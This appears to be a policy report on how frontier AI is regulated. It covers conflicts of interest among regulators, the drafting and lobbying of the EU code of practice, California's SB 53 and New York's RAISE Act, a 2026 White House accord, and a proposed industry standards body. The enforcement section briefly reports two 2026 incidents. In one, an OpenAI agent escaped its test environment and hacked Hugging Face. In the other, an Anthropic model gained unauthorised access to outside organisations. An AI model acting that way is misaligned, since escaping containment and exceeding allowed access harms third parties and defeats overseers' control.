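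The staff may have agreed with Anthropic about AI, and a shared view does not prove influence. But if an investor's charity helps to train or place officials, a rule limited to salaries and shares might not cover that support. Publishing who pays for each placement would at least let others judge whether there was influence.

### What the remedies cost

Making officials sell their shares in AI developers is probably the best place to start. It removes a clear reason to favour one company, and the government keeps their knowledge. The cost falls mainly on recruits, who may give up large future gains or find that shares in a private company are hard to sell. US law already lets officials postpone capital gains tax in some cases when they have to sell. Officials who have sold their shares may still favour a company because they hope to work there later.

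Recusal rules out little of a person's work when there are many companies to regulate. Suppose an AI institute tests models from three developers and hires an engineer from one of them. She can still do two-thirds of the work if she only has to avoid her old employer's models, but none of it if she also has to avoid its rivals, as Christiano does. The compromise for an expert witness could work here too, with the engineer helping on the tests but not setting the pass marks.

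Cooling-off periods vary in what they forbid. When Robert Khuzami left the SEC for a law firm, he could not appear before the agency on behalf of the firm's clients for a year, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, but he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. This kind of ban makes an official's contacts less valuable but preserves most of the job's value, so it does little to stop officials from favouring prospective employers before they leave. Banning officials from taking such jobs at all would do more to prevent favouritism, but it would also discourage more people from joining the agency.

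Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, has proposed a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they regulated. Seru, who co-wrote the banking study, told PBS that he and his co-authors were not convinced that the revolving door was to blame for ineffective regulation. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism but decline to recommend cooling-off periods. They say such limits could discourage talented people from joining, and that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

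Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The best-educated tended to leave soonest. If an AI institute banned staff from joining AI developers for a long period after leaving, it might keep them for longer but attract weaker candidates.

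A rule against returning to a former employer suits staff on loan better than it suits all staff. A government could hire engineers from developers permanently and refuse secondments that end with a return to the same company. It would lose people who want only a short break from industry, but they have the strongest reason to protect their old employer. For permanent staff, a ban on joining a developer after leaving government could cover only the few who decide whether a model passes, and the government could pay them during the ban.

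Higher public pay makes industry jobs less tempting, and it is the only one of these remedies that should make recruitment easier. Governments may not be able to match what frontier developers offer, but they would not have to match it for everyone. An institute could pay the most to the staff whose decisions matter most to the companies, in exchange for tighter limits on where they work next.

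## The European Union's code of practice: who held the pen

The European Union appointed independent experts to draft its first detailed safety rules for frontier AI and let developers comment. It did not hire or borrow the developers' engineers to write them.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It leaves open how thorough an evaluation must be and what a company must publish.

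A code of practice supplies those details. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the law, or show it in some other way, according to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which set out the drafting process. The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. If the experts had failed to produce an adequate code, the European Commission could have written common rules itself.

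### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, invited developers, other businesses, copyright holders, campaign groups and academics to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups and wrote the text. Nine of them were responsible for the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake.

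Chairs could have no financial or other interest that might affect their independence. Applicants had to declare direct and indirect interests, but the AI Office said only that it might publish the declarations. The chairs were unpaid. The call set no cooling-off period, so it did not automatically rule out someone who had recently left a developer.

These rules firewalled companies from drafting the code. Companies supplied information and objections, and the experts decided what to write. The AI Office and a board of member states' representatives then judged whether the code was adequate.

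Developers still had better access to the drafters than anyone else. In every round, the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to them. It promised to share the minutes with all participants.

The chairs considered 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on that draft and 336 on the second. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

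### What changed between the drafts

The table tracks three provisions through the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) and the final text.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
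| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Risks that every company must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Discrimination becomes optional | Four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation |
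| Publication of safety documents | Frameworks and reports, with redactions | Relevant information, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |

Companies came closest to getting what they asked for in the list of risks. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, drew on confidential lobbying papers from Google and Microsoft. Both companies asked, in identical words, for the chairs to move large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of optional risks. The chairs did so in the third draft. In the final text, discrimination is one of many examples a company must draw on when identifying the risks its model might pose, but it is not one of the four risks the company must always assess.

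The companies also had a legal argument. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker systems can also discriminate, so by this argument discrimination doesn't qualify. The chairs may have been persuaded by the argument, worried about losing the companies' support, or both.

Lobbying may not explain every cut to the list, either. The first draft had a separate entry for using AI to speed up AI research. The final text treats this as a possible source of other risks, and its entry on loss of control mentions models that build or improve other models. Corporate Europe Observatory does not report that any company asked for this change.

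The chairs kept the requirement for outside evaluation despite opposition from the industry, and added details that the first draft had lacked. A representative of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had pushed back against the requirement much less than against the copyright rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the final text, evaluators must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. They should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 working days for most tests. The company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

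The exceptions could undo some of this. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must do no better than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must have no other reason to think the new model is materially riskier. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes this exception as broad. For example, a developer that releases three sizes of a model at once may be able to show that the largest is safe and rely on that for the other two.

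That saves pointless work on smaller models. But the reference model can be one that was already on the market when the chairs published the code, if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore use a model that no outsider has ever tested to justify skipping outside testing of a later one.

A company can also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searches early (for instance, with a public call open for 20 working days) and cannot appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may reflect a real shortage of qualified evaluators. In the first draft, the chairs asked how the code should allow for how immature the evaluation industry was.

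The publication rule became weaker. The first draft would have had companies publish their safety frameworks and reports, except for information that was dangerous or too commercially sensitive. The final text asks only for summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still considers the summaries a significant improvement, since several companies had never released a safety framework. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no evidence of what companies requested on this point. The AI Office receives each company's full framework, so the change mainly affects outside researchers and the public.

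### The thresholds companies set themselves

Every version of the code left one of the most important decisions, which levels of risk are acceptable, to the companies. Each developer writes its own safety framework and defines the levels itself. In the first draft, the chairs asked participants what the levels should be and whether a consensus was forming. The final text requires companies to justify their levels but does not prescribe any.

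The chairs had no equivalent of the bank regulators' capital formula. If nobody outside the companies knows where a danger threshold should be, excluding company staff from drafting will not produce a better one.

The code's glossary also defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as best. This resembles the American Petroleum Institute's consensus standards. But many of the code's commitments require the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice.

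### Did the firewall hold?

There is no public evidence that a company wrote any part of the code. Critics complain that companies had too much access to the people who wrote it.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported list for the developers' workshops. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said the promised minutes never arrived. In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves, and had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones to put to the chairs. Campaign groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

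Developers may also have seen text that others had not. In June 2025, shortly before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading American companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz knew the Commission well, having recently retired from a senior post there. The article does not identify which passages changed as a result of this access.

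Companies saw the process differently. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that members of civil society led the working groups and called the rules "overly prescriptive". Google was right about the numbers, but a company that can put questions to the drafters directly may have more influence than hundreds of people voting on them.

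The independence rule for chairs did not cover the consultants who supported them. The AI Office used a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft to introduce its AI assistant to French companies, Intellera belonged to a group that works closely with several developers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments.

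People who summarise hundreds of comments can influence a draft without writing it, because a chair may never read the originals. But there is no evidence that the consultants slanted their summaries. The Commission had asked bidders to declare conflicts of interest, and an expert on public management told Corporate Europe Observatory that business ties are not automatically a conflict. A future code could apply the chairs' independence test to anyone who handles submissions.

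The Commission had not answered Corporate Europe Observatory's questions when the investigation appeared in April 2025. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two campaign groups then complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions. In their statement on the final safety chapter, the chairs did not address the lobbying allegations. They said the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

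### The power not to sign

Because the code was voluntary and the Commission wanted companies to sign it, they also had influence that a firewall around drafting could not remove. Meta described the second draft as "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. Google cast doubt on its participation. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

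A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had come to measure the code's success by the number of big companies that signed it. They pointed out that the Commission could have approved the code without those companies and given it general validity across the EU. Companies would then have had less to gain from threatening to stay out.

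The Commission and the member states' board accepted the code as an adequate voluntary tool. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the law's transparency and copyright requirements. It had objected to the copyright rules in particular.

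Meta has not signed the code. It said in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and in July it said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Apple, which was reportedly on the list for the developers' workshops, has not signed either. The Act still applies to both companies if they offer models that it covers.

Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence that the chairs did not simply give companies what they wanted. The other companies' signatures are harder to interpret, because they may have found the rules reasonable or may have preferred a known set of obligations to arguing with the AI Office case by case.

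The companies that signed the code have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure that they apply it consistently. Discussing unclear passages together makes sense, but it lets companies influence what the drafting chairs' wording means in practice. Publishing the taskforce's advice and inviting outside comments on it would reduce that risk.

### A stricter panel and a looser committee

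The AI Act also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and warn it about systemic risks. Article 68 requires the panel's members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must publish a declaration of interests, which the chairs of the code did not have to do. The AI Office must manage any conflicts of interest.

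One of the panel's tasks is to help develop methods for evaluating models (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*). The paper proposes adding a group of independent researchers, possibly within the panel, to keep evaluation standards up to date. The law also lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Together these powers would allow the EU to keep developers out of the design of official tests while still requiring them to provide access. The history of the cigarette test suggests that the EU should do this.

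The process for writing European technical standards has a much weaker firewall. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the AI Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, detailed rules written by European standards bodies. Two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee on AI. Its members are national standards organisations, and the experts they send to do the technical work can be employees of AI companies. European groups representing consumers and workers can take part but cannot vote.

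So far the committee has mainly worked on AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, which fall under a different part of the law. But the chairs described their code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. A company that followed such a standard would be legally presumed to comply with the law, a benefit the code does not give. Company employees, who were not allowed to write the code, could then help draft its replacement.

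The committee could still produce a good standard, since company engineers know which tests are practical. But in a similar system, the tobacco industry came to dominate the committee responsible for the cigarette test. The AI Office has to judge whether a standard is suitable before companies can rely on it, and it could ask the scientific panel to check the tests first.

### Enforcement since August 2026

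The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The first test came from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies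 monitor the use of their models.

Both companies had signed the code, which commits them to isolate models in secure environments to reduce the risk of escape. It also commits them to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that one of their models was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. But Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The law exempts models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

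The chairs anticipated part of this problem. In the final text, signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. That may help the AI Office argue that the companies broke their commitments, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law behind it. If the exemption applies, legislators will have to close the gap, and the chairs' firewall does not prevent companies from lobbying them.

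In early December, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were likely to face EU investigations, according to the Reuters story in Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). If the Commission pursues the questions about external evaluation, it may have to decide how far companies can rely on the code's exceptions.

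## The United States in 2026: company frameworks, a voluntary accord and an industry standards body

Under the EU's code, each company decides how much risk to accept, but the experts who drafted the code wrote most of the company's other duties. California and New York leave more to the companies by requiring each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules.

### What the states require

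California's law, usually called SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each company must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The topics include the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally.

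The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

The company decides most of the rest, including the thresholds and the tests. It must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not set how often they should test a model or how much access they should get. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

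Once published, the framework binds the company that wrote it. If the company breaks it, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The same applies if the company omits a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

This gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer can be fined for skipping an outside test only if it has committed to one before every release. Public criticism may encourage companies to promise more, since anyone can compare the published frameworks.

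New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions and the same ten topics, but differs on enforcement. The table draws on the two laws and on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Author of the safety framework | The developer | The developer |
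| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting rules |

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers will also have to pay the new office's running costs. The state sets each company's share, so a company cannot cut the office's funding over decisions it dislikes.

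The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for coverage. The EU's top rate of 3% would be $15 million for the same developer.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Otherwise, an incident is reportable only if one of the catastrophes the law defines causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar incident would probably be reportable only if it involved this kind of deception.

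### Judging is easier than specifying

*From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, set out the reasoning for this type of law. A legislature can write a specific rule, such as a named test every model must pass, or a general principle, such as a duty to keep risks low. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles suit a regulator that does not yet know which practices work but can tell careful companies from careless ones by their behavior.

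Schuett and colleagues gave this advice on the condition that regulators oversee companies closely and urgently build up their own expertise. They thought the rules should probably become more specific over time, and they assumed that developers were best placed to invent new safety practices. In the worked example, their advice would apply to a regulator that knows very little now and expects to learn.

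Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, make a similar case for SB 53. They think that acting too early could lock in bad rules and that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and say California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Similar laws have followed in New York and Illinois.

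Six people who worked on their report now have new employers. Among them, one writer joined Anthropic, an adviser joined OpenAI, and another writer moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. These moves show how few people there are to do this work, but they don't make the argument wrong.

Verification is the weak point. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services summaries of companies' internal risk assessments, but no right to inspect a model or order a test. German bank supervisors could reject a bank's risk model, but they still missed the bias in banks' estimates because they lacked some of the evidence. Regulators will find it easier to judge a company's practices than to specify them only if they have access to the same evidence as the company.

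SB 53 does give the state another source of information, because it protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they warn the attorney general or federal authorities of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Boeing's authorized representatives lacked a safe, direct way to give such warnings. The protection would be most useful if a company's public summary left out an alarming result that its staff had seen.

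California has since added to the law. The new act SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, "independent verification organizations" to assess new frontier models. AB 1405, also new, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

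### How the bills became milder

Both states considered stronger laws first. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Amendments also weakened SB 53. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and kept companies' assessments of internal models confidential, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Anthropic supported the amended version, while an association of Silicon Valley businesses opposed it.

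New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. The final version, from March 2026, dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that, in general, the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

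Corporate capture of the process could explain these cuts, but so could legislators' caution about a technology they did not understand. The Assembly's list of amendments does not show who requested each one. In either case, a firewall keeping companies out of drafting would have had little effect, because legislators and governors made the cuts after companies had lobbied them openly.

### Anthropic's bill and the money behind each side

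In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for federal law. According to Quartz (2026), the company wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", and wanted state laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. The proposal would let governments block dangerous releases and leave states free to regulate matters outside the federal law, such as child safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

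By October Anthropic was offering lawmakers the bill that Merchant criticised. The bill uses the same figures as California's SB 53, 50 people and $1 billion, to determine when the government may stop a release. A high threshold could therefore leave officials unable to act, whereas in SB 53 it only gives the public less information, because the figures there determine which risks a company must write about. Anthropic's bill also requires the danger to be imminent, which SB 53 does not. An official may suspect that a model will eventually help someone build a weapon but be unable to show that anyone is about to try.

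Even so, the bill would let the government block models, a power that no American state law currently provides. A company trying only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to have proposed it. But the company most likely to be blocked under the law has suggested how much proof the government should need before blocking a model.

Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that in June a Democrat and a Republican in the House released a draft bill that would require independent safety audits and incident reports. It would also override state laws on developing AI models for three years. If the override took effect but the audit requirement was weakly enforced, companies could have fewer obligations than they do now.

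Companies and their executives also spend money on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws, with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

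These sums are much larger than what the specialised AI companies had been spending on lobbying. In 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying and Anthropic $720,000, while Meta spent about $24 million across all its interests. A firewall that keeps company staff from drafting the rules does not limit campaign money, which can influence who drafts them. Money on both sides may partly cancel out, much as FDA committee members with ties to rival drug companies showed no clear bias, but the public has interests that neither side is paying to promote.

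### The accord of 29 September

President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord's main commitments. Each company would set up "robust internal controls" and work with an independent external auditor to check them. A committee of the company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. He expected to appoint about ten people to watch over the arrangement, and someone to oversee it.

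The companies were already doing some of what the accord covers, or had promised to. The external auditor may be the most useful part, but it reports to directors of the company it audits. Boeing's procedures similarly sent its representatives' concerns through the company first.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called the result "a statement of principles" that set expectations for the industry. Trump said that the companies would be policing each other. The nuclear utilities did that by sending inspectors into one another's plants, but the accord has no similar provision.

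The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", but on the same day Trump promised not to limit AI development and rejected calls for guardrails. That makes the accord look more like a substitute for legislation than a step toward it, so it would probably fail the tobacco guidelines' test for voluntary codes.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought that the accord balanced room for innovation with regulation, and pointed out that innovation also includes making models safer. But his colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Khanna criticised the pledge three days later. Amodei had said at the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", and within weeks his company was promoting a bill that would have legal force.

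### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

FINRA's members fund it, but their control over it is limited. Public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on its board. A federal agency, the SEC, supervises it, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The law generally requires firms that deal in securities with the public to join, so a broker that dislikes the rules cannot leave and keep doing that business. FINRA can also fine its members and expel them from the business.

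Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wanted a body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry so that it could afford skilled staff and computing power. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board, though he did not say they should be a majority. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models. Developers would at first share these models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

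The body would consult the companies when developing its first tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train models to do well on them. If the body makes that change, it would be a sensible response to the problem that ruined the cigarette test.

The idea quickly gained support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version that the SEC would oversee. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the FAA that could block a model's release from its first day.

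The federal part of the plan then stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing their own standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

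Later that month the planned body had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The plan included no government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had considered several well-known people for chief executive. They had not said what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

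The plan therefore keeps FINRA's industry funding but drops the federal supervision. No law requires developers to join, and no penalties have been announced. These omissions matter because INPO, which also lacked legal powers, got what it wanted at Peach Bottom only after a federal regulator had closed the plant.

SEC supervision of AI standards would have let a president use the standards body to punish a developer he disliked. Gadinis points out that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, and Anthropic has already had a dispute of this kind with the defence department. Keeping the government out avoids that danger but leaves no one who could force a developer to comply.

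FINRA's record is mixed despite its safeguards. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it, and Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In 2022 it gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted. Kahn reports that it labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it is not neutral, but its count relied on public records that others can check.

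### Meta stays out, and competitors have to be careful

Zuckerberg advised Trump against the standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). He then signed the accord, under which each company works with its own auditor. Meta refused to sign the EU's code. The company may simply distrust standards written by its competitors. It has some reason to, since three rivals could choose tests that suited their own models.

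A voluntary body cannot do much about a developer that refuses to join. Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, partly because their shared insurer required membership or something equivalent. If Meta stays outside the Standards Authority, the members will pay for testing and accept delays that a competitor avoids, which gives them a reason to keep the standards low.

American antitrust law is a further obstacle because it restricts agreements among competitors, and a safety standard can easily become a way to keep a rival's product off the market. For example, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a safety code for boilers, and an executive of one manufacturer was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted it. He helped draft an inquiry to the committee about a competing device made by Hydrolevel. The official reply suggested that such a device was unsafe,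 and his company's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

The case supports a firewall around interpreting the rules, because interpreting the code was enough to let the executive misuse it. If the Standards Authority certifies auditors and judges test results, employees of one developer should have no say in how the Authority applies the rules to another.

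Federal supervision would also have reduced the antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC the job of overseeing those rates. A purely private AI body would not have that protection. A 2004 law reduces the antitrust exposure of some standards bodies, but not that of the companies that take part in them.

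Publishing a common test is unlikely to cause much antitrust trouble. Agreeing to delay products is much riskier, because competitors that jointly agreed to release fewer models would look a lot like a cartel, even if they did it to prevent a disaster. Hassabis suggested that his standards body might coordinate such a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough. The more the companies want the body to do for safety, the more they need either a supervising agency or an exemption from Congress.

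### Who should pay to define "safe"

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in July 2026, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy instead propose splitting a standards body's work into three parts and funding each separately. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST.

The first part is deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral funders outside the industry should pay for this, so that no AI company's money influences the standard it has to meet. The second part is shared testing tools, which would make results from different evaluators comparable. Companies would pay for these, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that produces common benchmarks. The third part is the evaluations themselves, for which they suggest institutions with a record of public service,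 such as the research organisation RAND working alongside a civil-rights group.

This firewall keeps developers out of drafting but still uses the industry's money and skills. Companies could also lend engineers to build the tools. A developer that wanted an easier standard could not threaten the budget, although it could still withhold its models. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore write funding and access into the same multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover models the company uses only internally.

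Tools and standards are hard to keep separate. If the shared tools can measure whether a model gives accurate instructions for making a toxin but not whether it can coach a beginner through the work, the people defining "safe" may settle for testing the instructions, much as European lawmakers settled for the existing cigarette test. The people who write the standard should also have the power to reject a tool or order a new one.

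Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would supply the neutral funding. Governments are the obvious candidates, but their grants can come with political conditions. Charities may have investments in AI companies or strong views about them.

Accounting offers a compromise. The profession set up an international standards board in 1973, which Gadinis describes as "a club" for its first quarter-century. In 2001, after the SEC had refused to recognise its rules, the board cut its ties with the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time, gave up their positions at accounting firms, and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

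Since 2002 the American accounting board has been funded mainly by a compulsory fee on listed companies, which cannot refuse to pay when they dislike a new standard. New York's charge on AI developers works similarly. These examples suggest that a complete ban on industry money may be unnecessary, as long as no company can choose how much to give or to whom.

### Can an auditor be independent if the company pays?

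The accord, the Standards Authority and SB 53 all give a role to outside auditors or evaluators. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated, a practice that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

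The best test of a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

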